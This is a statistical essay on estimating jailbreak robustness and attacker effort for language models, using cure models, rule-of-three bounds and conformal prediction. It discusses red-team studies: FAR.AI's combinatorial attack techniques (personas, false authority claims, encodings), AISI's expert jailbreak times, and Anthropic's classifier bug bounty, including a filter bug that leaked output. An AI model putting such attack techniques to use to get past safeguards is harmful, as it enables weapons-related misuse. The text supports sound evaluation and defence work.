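Both methods rarely pass a test that is much too short. On the borderline, where one group has reached exactly 99 percent, they pass it at about three times the nominal rate of 5 percent. They also fail most tests that are only slightly longer than necessary. A red-teamer with about 500 prompts per category could count on passing only after breaking about 999 in 1,000 of the susceptible prompts. That would take about 740 attempts per prompt under the Weibull fit and about 14,000 under the log-normal fit.

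### The RECeUS ratio

RECeUS, which Selukar and Othus proposed in 2023, replaces the hypothesis test with a fitted model. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe the steps. The analyst fits several latency distributions, each with and without a cured group, and chooses the model with the best AIC. If the best model has no cured group, a cure model is not appropriate. Otherwise the analyst checks that the estimated π is above 0.025 and that the ratio

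r = S_u(τ) / S(τ)

is below 0.05. The probability that an unbroken unit is susceptible after all is (1 − π) × r, so a ratio below 0.05 means that at least 95 percent of the survivors are immune according to the fitted model. For the leukemia patients, the Weibull cure model had the best AIC and r was 0.006.

The 200 prompts fail at the AIC step because a log-logistic distribution with a power-law tail and no immune prompts beats the Weibull cure model by about 1.5 AIC points. The margin is small, but the Weibull cure model would also fail the next step, with a ratio of 0.119/0.395 = 0.30.

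An analyst who tried only the geometric latency would get the opposite answer. The geometric cure model easily beats the version without immune prompts, its π is 0.39, and its ratio is 0.025, so it passes every check. The reliability of RECeUS therefore depends on the candidate models, which for jailbreaks should include at least one heavy-tailed model without an immune group, such as the beta-geometric.

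Silva-Resende and colleagues compare the height of the plateau with the π of a fitted Weibull cure model, and take a large gap as evidence that follow-up was too short. Their null hypothesis is that follow-up is sufficient, so a data set can pass just because it is small or noisy. The gap for the 200 prompts is 39.5 − 31.3 = 8.2 percentage points. The standard errors of the two estimates are 3.5 and 9 points, so the gap has a standard error of at least 5.5 points, whatever the correlation between the estimates. The gap is therefore not significant at the 5 percent level, although the same fit implies that 16 of the 79 survivors are only slow to break. Yuen and Musta consider it safer to make insufficient follow-up the null hypothesis, because wrongly assuming sufficient follow-up does more harm than the opposite mistake.

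### Correcting a curve that is still falling

In 2019 Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom proposed a correction for tests that end too early, based on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the far tails of distributions. Maller and colleagues give the formula. Choose a fraction y between 0 and 1. Let D₁ be the share of prompts that broke between attempts yτ and τ, and D₂ the share that broke between y²τ and yτ. With R = D₂/D₁, the estimated share of prompts still to break is

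D₁ / (R − 1)

With y = 1/2, each stretch covers a doubling of the attempts. If new breaks fall by the same factor R with every doubling, as they do under a power law, future stretches will add D₁/R, D₁/R² and so on. The formula is the sum of that series.

In the 200-prompt example, 17 prompts broke in attempts 51 to 100. There is no recorded count for attempts 26 to 50, but it would be about 20 under both the Weibull cure model and the beta-geometric model. R is then 20/17, and the correction is 0.085/0.176 = 0.48. Adding 48 percentage points to the 60.5 percent already broken gives more than 100 percent, so the estimated immune fraction is zero.

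A 2022 version, for distributions with lighter tails, in effect assumes that the number of new breaks falls by a constant factor from one stretch of attempts to the next of equal length. Applied to attempts 51 to 75 and 76 to 100, it gives an immune fraction of 33 percent if the breaks follow the beta-geometric model, in which no prompts are immune, and about 34 percent if they follow the Weibull cure model, in which 31 percent are. The power-law correction finds no immune prompts even in the second case. Maller and colleagues report that both corrections did well in simulations with insufficient follow-up, and the originators have methods for choosing the stretches from the data. But an analyst still has to decide which kind of tail applies, and 100 attempts are not enough to show that.

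### Continuing the 200-prompt test

Running more attempts makes it possible to distinguish the two models. Under the beta-geometric model, which assumes no immune prompts, the unbroken share falls from 39 percent after 100 attempts to 25 percent after 500, 20 percent after 1,000 and 10 percent after 10,000. Someone who treated the apparent plateau as the immune fraction would therefore report a smaller number after each longer test. Under the Weibull cure model, the unbroken share is 32 percent after 500 attempts and stays at 31 percent from 1,000 onward.

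The table gives the number of further breaks that each model predicts among the 79 survivors.

| Testing continues to attempt | Geometric cure | Weibull cure | Log-normal cure | Beta-geometric, no immune prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| 500 | 1 | 16 | 25 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 16 | 30 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 16 | 35 | 59 |

Doubling the budget to 200 attempts would rule out the geometric model but little else. At 500, the predictions of the fitted Weibull and beta-geometric models differ enough to distinguish the two. A tester who chose the beta-geometric model whenever at least 23 of the 79 broke, and the Weibull model otherwise, would be wrong about 3 percent of the time if the Weibull model were true and about 5 percent of the time if the beta-geometric model were. Distinguishing the beta-geometric model from the log-normal cure model would take several thousand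 attempts.

These error rates are calculated as if the fitted parameters were exact. A Weibull cure model with π fixed at 20 percent also fits the first 100 attempts well, and it predicts 32 further breaks. Thirty further breaks would therefore be strong evidence against an immune fraction of 31 percent, but not against every Weibull cure model. They would leave 49 of the 200 prompts unbroken, which would lower the 95 percent upper limit on π from about 45 to about 30 percent.

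The analyst would then refit the model to all 500 attempts. The next table shows the results of refitting the Weibull cure model at increasing cut-offs, if the breaks arrive as each account predicts.

| Cut-off | Estimated π if no prompts are immune | Estimated π if 31% are immune |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 31% |
| 500 | 22% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 31% |

The steady fall in the first column of estimates is the warning sign that the model is wrong. A chi-square goodness-of-fit test would usually miss the error, even at 1,000 attempts, where the Weibull cure model estimates that 18 percent of prompts are immune and the data contain none. In the second column, the estimate stays steady and its standard error shrinks from 9 percentage points to just over 3.

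### Refit, predict and extend

A tester can turn this into a routine procedure.

1. Before testing, fix the cut-offs and reserve part of the budget for an extension. In the example, the first 100 attempts per prompt use about 10,500 attempts in total, because broken prompts drop out. Going on to 500 would take about 24,000 more under the beta-geometric model, so the reserve has to be larger than the first stage.
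2. After the first stage, fit several cure models and at least one heavy-tailed model without an immune group. Discard those that clearly don't fit.
3. Refit the remaining models at earlier cut-offs, treating every later break as censored, and plot the estimated π against the cut-off with its confidence interval.
4. Write down how many breaks each model predicts in the extension. To allow for uncertain parameters, simulate new data sets from the fitted model, refit it to each, and use the spread of the resulting predictions.
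5. Run the extension on all the survivors, or on a random sample of them if the budget is too small.
6. Compare the count with the predictions, refit the models to all the data, and add the new estimates to the plot.

Testers need to fix the cut-offs in advance because the verdict can change with them, and not always in the expected direction. If they choose a cut-off afterwards, they may be able to get either answer. In Yuen and Musta's data on 1,233 breast cancer patients, the original Maller-Zhou test found sufficient follow-up at 320 months (p = 0.018) but not at 340 or 347. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a transplant study of 48 patients with up to 1.6 years of follow-up. The evidence for a cure model was weak in the full data, but favored one when they cut the data off at one year. They suspected that reporting had changed after the first year, when active monitoring ended.

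People should check every break in the extension, since even a good automated judge could make enough errors to reverse the result. If 63 of the 79 survivors are immune and the judge wrongly reports a break on one failed attempt in 1,000, about 21 of the 63 will appear to break between attempts 101 and 500. Adding the 16 genuine breaks gives a total of about 37, which is more than the beta-geometric model predicts if no prompts are immune.

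If the estimated π keeps falling from one cut-off to the next, the tester should not report it as an immune fraction, even if the latest model fits well. The estimate deserves more weight if it holds steady over a tenfold increase in attempts and the extra attempts produce about as many breaks as the cure model predicted. Even then, it would include any prompts whose success rates are too low to show up within the extended budget. In the best-of-N experiments with up to 10,000 attempts per prompt, many requests that survived the first 100 attempts broke later, so a tester should expect the estimate to fall and plan for more than one extension.

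## Bounding the effort for a model that was never broken

In the 200-prompt example, an analyst had 121 breaks to fit. A well-defended model may give none. Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts on each of 200 prompts and all 10,000 fail. The likelihood of this record under a mixture cure model is

[π + (1 − π) S_u(50)]^200

The likelihood of this record reaches its maximum of 1 if either π = 1 or S_u(50) = 1, regardless of the other's value. The assumption that every prompt is immune therefore fits the record perfectly. But the record would also have a probability of 99 percent if no prompt were immune and every attempt had a one in a million chance of success.

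Software may print an estimate anyway. With a geometric latency and no breaks, the EM algorithm's estimate of the success rate drops to zero after the first round. Each survivor's weight is then 1 − π, and the estimated immune fraction π never changes again, so the final estimate depends on the starting values. With the same data and a starting π of 0.2, the algorithm returns an immune fraction of 76 percent if the success rate starts at 5 percent and 21 percent if it starts at 0.1 percent.

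### The limit after n failures

The record does still put an upper limit on the success rate. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996.

| Failed attempts | Upper limit on the success rate | Lower limit on the average effort to first break |
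|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 attempts |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 attempts |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 334 attempts |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,339 attempts |

The last column is 1/p_max, which is only about a third of the effort already spent. It is this low because the first n failures don't rule out a success rate of p_max, the upper limit, and at that rate another n attempts would have a 95 percent chance of producing a break.

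For the 200 prompts with 50 attempts each, the average success rate is below 0.03 percent. This holds even if the rate differs between prompts, because uneven rates with the same average make zero breaks less likely. The limit for any single prompt is 5.8 percent, because only its own 50 attempts count. One prompt with a rate of 5.8 percent among 199 immune ones would give an average of 0.029 percent, still under the limit for the set, so a tester who worries about a particular request has to use the attempts on that request.

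### Attempts that fail together

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose 1,000 attempts consist of 20 templates with 50 wordings each. If all wordings of a template always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 20 independent trials, and the upper limit would rise from 0.3 to 14 percent.

For weaker correlation, the usual correction for clustered samples divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per template and ρ is the correlation between two attempts that share a template. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 attempts count as about 169 independent ones, and the limit is 1.8 percent. The correction is rough when there are no breaks. If the templates' success rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the limit is instead about 0.9 percent.

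A tester can't estimate ρ from failures alone, because there are no successes to cluster. The estimate has to come from a weaker model that the same templates did break, and the tester has to assume that ρ is the same for both models. Drawing a new template at random for every attempt is safer, because the attempts are then independent draws from the attack family.

### Four models and 1,500 attacks

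FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough published test with unbroken models. It tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in a domain.

Timm and colleagues built each attack by combining techniques from a set of 67, mostly adapted from public sources. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a technical manual with a missing chapter for the model to fill in. The others are 21 additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 ways of encoding or transforming the text, and six fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the core strategies, and an experienced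 red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

The 360 requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 in each domain. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they used three stages, with separate results for each model and domain:

1. Try the attack on eight of the domain's requests and keep it if at least four succeed.
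2. Try it on 24 other requests and keep it if at least half succeed.
3. Run it on all 72 and count it as universal if at least 75 percent succeed.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
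| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

If each model counts as one observation, two of the four are unbroken. The exact 95 percent interval for the unbroken share runs from about 7 to 93 percent, and even that assumes the four are a random sample of models. Timm and colleagues also tested three earlier models and found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 but not in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Four unbroken models out of seven would give an interval from 18 to 90 percent, but the earlier models come from the same developers as the later ones, so they add less information than three independent models would.

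A model without a universal jailbreak may still be jailbroken on individual requests. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of breaking the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt at 1.4 percent for chemical weapons requests.

The judge's errors also made the 75 percent threshold harder to reach. An answer counted as a success only if it passed three automated checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the three checks together missed 23.6 percent of the real breaks and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failures as breaks. If those error rates applied evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks but don't think this affects the comparison between models. The miss rate comes entirely from answers by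 Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In random audits of 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, people found no real breaks, so the judge's miss rate on these better-defended models is unknown.

### Pricing a universal jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Most attackers need only one, so an appendix to the FAR.AI report estimates what a single attacker would spend to find it. This attacker draws attacks from the pool in random order and tries each on eight requests. If an attack works on at least half of them, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops at the first attack that passes. A power calculation set the number at 103, the smallest sample for which an attack with a true success rate of 75 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing, and one with a true rate of 85 percent has at least an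 80 percent chance of passing.

The expected cost is

c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × V/W × R

where c is the average price of a request, s is the average chance that an attack passes the eight-request screen, and V is the number of attacks in the pool. W adds up each attack's chance of passing both the screen and the full test, so it is roughly the number of usable universal jailbreaks in the pool. For the full test, the calculation counts success rates of 50 percent or less as zero and discounts those between 50 and 90 percent.

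Suppose a request costs 10 cents, 4 percent of 1,000 attacks pass the screen, and W is 20. The attacker tries 50 attacks and makes an average of 11.8 requests per attack, which costs $59 before applying the last factor.

R corrects for jailbreaks that are variations of each other. For two attacks u and v, the overlap ρ_uv is the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques in the two together, leaving out any that every attack in the pool contains. Two attacks with four techniques each, two of them in common, have an overlap of 2/6. If w_v is the chance that attack v passes both steps, then

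R = Σ_u Σ_v w_u w_v ρ_uv / Σ_v w_v²

If all k successes are certain and every pair has the same overlap ρ, R simplifies to 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For twenty jailbreaks with an overlap of one third, R is 7.3, and the estimated cost rises from $59 to $433.

The correction is hard to justify for the attacker the formula describes. Someone who draws at random from a pool with 20 successes in 1,000 will need about 50 draws on average, whether the 20 are near-copies or all different. Similarity matters for an attacker with a different toolkit, which may lack the one technique that all 20 near-copies share. It also makes the estimated share of successes a less certain guide to other pools, which would be a reason for a wider interval rather than a higher estimate of effort.

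By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Without the screen, the ranges are $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology because the random search found no universal jailbreak there on either model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that both models broke for under $300, which is correct for the simple average, but in the appendix even Gemini's cheapest domain is slightly above $300.

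### Where the $14,200 comes from

If no attack in the pool works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then replace W with 2.996, the rule of three applied to attacks instead of attempts. If 1,000 attacks fail, at most about 0.3 percent of such attacks are universal, so an attacker would need to try at least 334 on average to find one that is. They report a resulting bound of more than $14,200 for every domain on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

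With a pool of 1,000, the $14,200 bound implies about $42.50 per attack, or 41 cents per request if the attacker runs all 103 requests. But an attacker who uses the screen would drop nearly every attack on these models after eight requests, and at the same price per request the formula would give about $1,100. The appendix lists $14,200 both for the attacker who screens and for the one who doesn't, and the printed formula can't produce the same figure for both. The $14,200 is easier to explain as a bound for an attacker who fully tests every candidate.

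The figure also doesn't reflect each model's own prices. The same figure appears for Grok 4.5 in biology, although the whole random search on Grok cost only about $3,700 (63 jailbreaks at $58 each). That search included at least 40,000 requests, so each request cost at most about 9 cents on average. Readers therefore can't use the bound to rank the unbroken models or domains.

Timm and colleagues interpret the bound as 95 percent confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The calculation only supports a minimum for the average cost across many attackers. If three in every 1,000 attacks were universal, 63 percent of attackers would find one before spending $14,200, and 5 percent would need no more than about $730. The bound also depends on how much FAR.AI tested. Another 1,000 failed attacks would double it without any change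 in the models.

The 0.3 percent limit is sound for attackers who draw at random from the same toolkit, because for them the 1,000 attacks are close to independent draws. For someone who invents a new core strategy, the test is closer to 23 trials, and the limit on the chance that the new strategy works would be about 12 percent. Expertise also matters, since 77 percent of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46 and 2 percent.

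The 500 expert attacks that failed on the other two models give a separate limit of 0.6 percent, but they reflect the judgment of one person. Surviving the test "is not a certificate of safety", according to the announcement. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, such as GCG, because of their cost. Timm and colleagues expect such attacks to be particularly effective against the most robust models.

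### The probability that a survivor is immune

A Bayesian analysis can give a probability of immunity even without any breaks. The calculation is the same as for survivors in a fitted cure model, but the analyst has to supply π and S_u from outside the data. Here S_u(n) is the chance that a breakable prompt survives n attempts, averaged over the success rates the analyst considers plausible.

Suppose the analyst gives immunity even odds before the test (π = 0.5) and then observes 100 failures. If the susceptible rates follow the Beta(0.3, 5) distribution from the 200-prompt example, S_u is 0.39 and the probability of immunity is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.39), or 72 percent. If the analyst instead treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, S_u is 1/101 and the probability is 99 percent.

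The table compares these with two other assumptions. One uses Biroli's fitted barriers for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the other gives every breakable prompt a success rate of one in a million.

| Success rates of breakable prompts | After 100 failures | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Beta(0.3, 5) | 72% | 83% | 91% |
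| Biroli's fit | 58% | 72% | 89% |
| All one in a million | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The uniform distribution is a strong assumption, even though it looks neutral, because it gives a breakable prompt only a 1 percent chance of having a success rate below 1 percent. Under that assumption, 18 failures raise the probability of immunity from 50 to 95 percent. Under the Beta(0.3, 5) distribution, the same increase takes about 85,000 failures.

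The result depends just as much on starting with even odds of immunity. If the analyst starts with a 1 percent probability instead, 100 failures raise it only to 2.5 percent with the beta distribution. A low starting value would suit an unfiltered model, because random sampling arguably gives almost any answer some chance of appearing. A filter that blocks every known wording would favor a higher value.

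An analyst could borrow a distribution of success rates from other models, such as the beta distributions that *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models* fits to attacks that broke most requests on two models. But a model that has withstood every attack is probably not typical of those models. In FAR.AI's test, 1.8 percent of random attacks were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that share had been the same on Claude Fable 5, the chance of 1,000 attacks all failing would have been about one in 80 million. The success rate on Fable 5 must be far lower, but the Gemini results aren't enough to estimate how much lower.

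A Bayesian analyst can also forecast the next stage of testing, and more testing can show whether the forecast was badly wrong. For a prompt that has survived 100 attempts, the beta distribution gives a 14 percent chance of a break in the next 900 with even odds of immunity, and a 49 percent chance with no possibility of immunity. The uniform distribution gives 0.9 percent with even odds and 90 percent with no possibility of immunity.

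### Lower bounds without an immune fraction

Conformal prediction gives a lower bound on effort without a prior or a latency distribution. It assumes that the units are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If five models are exchangeable, the fifth has a one in five chance of being the easiest to break, so with 80 percent probability it will take at least as much effort as the easiest of the first four. This bound holds even if none of the others can ever be broken, because a model that nobody has broken counts only as harder than the easiest one. Four models can't support more than 80 percent confidence, and models from competing developers are hardly exchangeable, so the method is more useful when the units are prompts.

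Davidov and colleagues developed it for the number of responses a model generates before the first unsafe one. For each new prompt, they want a number L such that at least 90 percent of prompts need L or more responses. The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Generate many responses to each training prompt, and train a model to predict quantiles, such as the number of responses by which a prompt like this one would have a 10 percent chance of having produced an unsafe answer.
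3. For each calibration prompt, choose a stopping point by lottery with known odds. In their preferred design, the tester either goes as far as a predicted quantile, up to a fixed cap, or doesn't run the prompt at all.
4. For each quantile level, estimate the share of calibration prompts that produce an unsafe answer before their predicted number. Each prompt that the lottery selected counts with a weight of one divided by its odds.
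5. Use the highest level for which this share, and the share at every lower level, is at most 10 percent. For a new prompt, L is the predicted quantile at that level.

Suppose each of 1,000 calibration prompts has a one in four chance of selection. If 20 of the selected prompts produce an unsafe answer before their predicted number, the estimated share is 20 × 4/1,000, or 8 percent, and the level is acceptable. If 27 do so at the next level, the estimated share is 10.8 percent and that level is too high.

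Davidov and colleagues choose each prompt's selection probability to minimize the average weight for a given budget, because equal probabilities would waste budget on prompts that need long runs. As long as no probability reaches 1, each is inversely proportional to the square root of the prompt's planned run length, so a prompt with a run four times as long is half as likely to be selected.

The guarantee holds for any language model, and it doesn't require the predictions in step 2 to be accurate. Poor predictions only make the bounds less informative. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the share of new prompts that reach their bound is at least

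90% − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n]

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight. With 20,000 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 4 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed share is about 83 percent. With 200 prompts, it is only 58 percent even if the tester runs every one of them, so the formal guarantee means little for a typical set of harmful requests.

In practice, the method came much closer to its target. Davidov and colleagues tested it on 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a set designed to provoke toxic completions. They generated about 30 million responses with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and used an automatic classifier to label the toxic ones. The optimized design stayed near 90 percent at every budget, and its bounds rose as the budget grew. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious on these data but missed the target in a simulation.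 A lottery with the same odds for every prompt gave invalid and unstable bounds when the budget was small.

This works even if a prompt is immune. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, a later paper from the same research group, treats the time to an event that never occurs as infinite, so it exceeds any finite bound. The tester only has to know whether a prompt lasted as long as L, not whether it would have lasted forever.

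A 90 percent lower bound depends on the easiest tenth of the prompts, so it contains little information about the survivors. In the 200-prompt example, a bound that ignored differences between prompts would be two attempts, because the share of prompts broken first exceeds 10 percent at the second attempt in both the Weibull cure model and the beta-geometric model. The prediction model can give harder prompts higher bounds only if it can identify them from their content.

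If no prompt breaks, the bound can't extend past the number of attempts made on each prompt. Suppose 200 prompts drawn at random all survive 100 attempts each. The rule of three, applied to prompts, then gives 95 percent confidence that at least 98.5 percent of prompts from the same source would also survive 100 attempts.

### Changing the budget during an attack

Davidov and colleagues have to fix the odds for each prompt before seeing any responses to it. That suits repeated sampling, but in a long conversation a tester wants to continue when the model starts to comply and stop when it doesn't. Feldman and Romano's *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (May 2026) addresses this problem with DAPRO, which allocates the budget dynamically in multi-turn tests.

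A stopping rule that reacts to the conversation can still give valid weights if it sets the probability of continuing before each turn and then decides at random with that probability. Suppose a tester always continues after the first turn, then continues with probability 1/2 after a vague answer and 1/4 after a flat refusal. A conversation that continues past the first turn, one vague answer and one flat refusal had a 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 chance of getting that far, so it gets a weight of eight.

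*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* draws on both earlier methods and handles tasks that arrive one at a time. Its method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an AI agent will need to succeed at each task. It then chooses at random, with known probabilities, whether to run the task up to that bound or skip it. When a task overruns, PROBE raises later bounds. For skipped tasks, it uses a predicted chance of overrunning. It uses the tasks it does run to correct for errors in these predictions, so the errors cancel on average even if the predictions are poor.

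In tests on software engineering and document retrieval, PROBE's bounds covered close to its target of 90 percent of tasks. The uncalibrated predictions covered too few tasks, while a simpler correction covered too many and gave looser bounds. The same approach could bound the number of steps before an unsafe action, but the paper warns against treating such a guarantee as a complete certificate of safety.

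### The population behind the guarantee

A conformal guarantee covers new cases from the same source as the calibration data. Davidov and colleagues assume prompts are independent draws from one distribution, but allow the attempts on a single prompt to depend on each other in any way. The guarantee therefore still holds when an attacker revises each message after a refusal, as long as later attackers behave like those in the calibration set.

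*Conf-Guard* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to halt conversations before a jailbreak, describes a setting that meets this condition. Each conversation comes from an attacker who is chosen at random from a fixed pool and tries as hard as possible to break the model. The guarantee would cover another attacker from that pool but not someone who joins later with a new technique. A developer who calibrates on hired red-teamers would have to argue that real attackers resemble them.

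The guarantee is also an average over the whole population. If 80 percent of requests concern fraud and 20 percent concern weapons, coverage of 95 percent for fraud and 70 percent for weapons still gives 90 percent overall. Davidov and colleagues warn that users can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90 percent of them will reach those bounds. They also treat the classifier's labels as correct, so the guarantee applies to the first response the classifier flags.

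Prompts that have already survived a test are another such selection. After 100 failures, a tester wants to know how much longer the remaining prompts will last, and a bound of two attempts for the original set doesn't answer that. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) provides a guarantee for units that have survived to a given time. The coverage approaches the target as the calibration set grows, if the analyst can estimate the censoring pattern accurately. In the 200-prompt example, the beta-geometric model predicts that a tenth of the survivors will break by about attempt 144. To replace that prediction with a conformal bound, a tester would need a calibration set in which many prompts survived 100 attempts and stayed under attack well beyond that.

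## What a robustness claim may say

"The model resists jailbreaks" can mean at least five things, which need very different evidence. The table orders them from weakest to strongest, using the 200 prompts that each received up to 100 attempts.

| Claim | For the 200 prompts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share unbroken at the tested budget | 39.5 percent survived 100 attempts | A defined test, checked verdicts, and stopping rules unrelated to how hard a prompt is |
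| Upper limit on the success rate | 100 failures put the rate for a prompt chosen in advance below 3 percent | Independent attempts drawn from the stated attack family |
| Forecast at a larger budget | 20 to 31 percent would survive 1,000 attempts, depending on the model | A named tail, rival models, and a check of earlier forecasts against later attempts |
| Immune fraction for this attack family | Anything from 0 to about 45 percent | A full run through a finite list with deterministic output, or proof that a filter stops every wording. Otherwise, an assumption about the tail |
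| Robustness to attacks in general | No support | A reason why no attack could work, such as a model that never learned the information |

The upper limit is valid only for a prompt, or a whole set of prompts, that the tester chose before seeing the results. The 79 unbroken prompts don't qualify, because the tester singled them out for surviving. Applying the rule of three to their 7,900 failed attempts would give an average success rate below 0.04 percent. But under the beta-geometric model, which fits the records without assuming that any prompts are immune, their average success rate is 0.28 percent, about seven times the supposed limit.

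More attempts from the same attack family can strengthen every claim in the table except the last. They replace a forecast with a count and can lower the highest immune fraction that fits the records. Suppose a tester could run random rewordings forever and learned that exactly 62 of the 200 prompts never break. A new attack family might still break none of the 62 or all of them, and the tester's records would be the same either way. So no amount of data from one family can justify going from an immune fraction to a claim of robustness in general. On GPT-5.1, for example, more than half of the prompts that survived in English broke in another language.

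The attacker model's strength is also part of the attack family. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested four automated attacks on more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. Success rates fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A prompt that looks immune with one attacker model may therefore break under the same attack with a stronger one.

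### Effort figures from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works with leading AI companies to attack their safeguards and measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes on the older system and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long.

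Both efforts ended in a break, so neither time is censored, but there is only one observation per system. If the hazard were constant on each system, the 95 percent interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to about 1,600. The times also cover different work, since ten minutes was enough to find and apply a publicly known attack, while the seven hours included developing a new one. Anyone who later learned the new attack could probably use it on an unpatched system in much less than seven hours.

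The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the rise as a change "between model generations". AISI's own account is narrower, reporting much less progress on some systems, on harms other than biological misuse, and on models whose weights anyone can download.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. That 30-fold gap is nearly as large as the gap between the two systems, so a claim about effort has to specify the domain. Davies also reported a range from about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different companies, and called time a "pretty rough metric".

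An outsider would probably need longer than AISI to develop a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers could see how the company's filters scored their attempts, which helped them refine their attacks. AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the one that took seven hours.

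AISI had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of the report. In May 2026 its red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reprinted from the New York Times. This record is a strong reason not to infer general robustness from one set of failed attacks, but it doesn't prove that every future system will break. Even 30 breaks in 30 systems would be consistent with up to about 10 percent of similar systems withstanding the same team.

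### Constitutional Classifiers, before and after a change

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what users send and what the model writes. The company trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

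Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours red-teaming over two months, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no one got more than six.

One report appeared to succeed, but it relied on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after a filter had flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, which is reasonable for a claim about the classifiers. But it should count in a claim about the whole system, because a real attacker could have used the error.

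The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic changed it and opened a new version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. This time participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

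The demonstration doesn't show that the changed system was weaker. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 4,720-hour bounty would end without one 28 percent of the time. By the rule of three, the bounty supported a claim of fewer than one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours or so, and the demonstration's result is consistent with that limit. A claim that the classifiers were robust to universal jailbreaks in general would have been refuted within days of the demonstration's opening.

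These calculations treat all hours as equal, which they probably weren't. The average participant spent 26 hours on the bounty and 11 on the demonstration. All the full passes came after the first five days of the demonstration, perhaps because people had to build on what they had learned. The demonstration also helped attackers, because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week.

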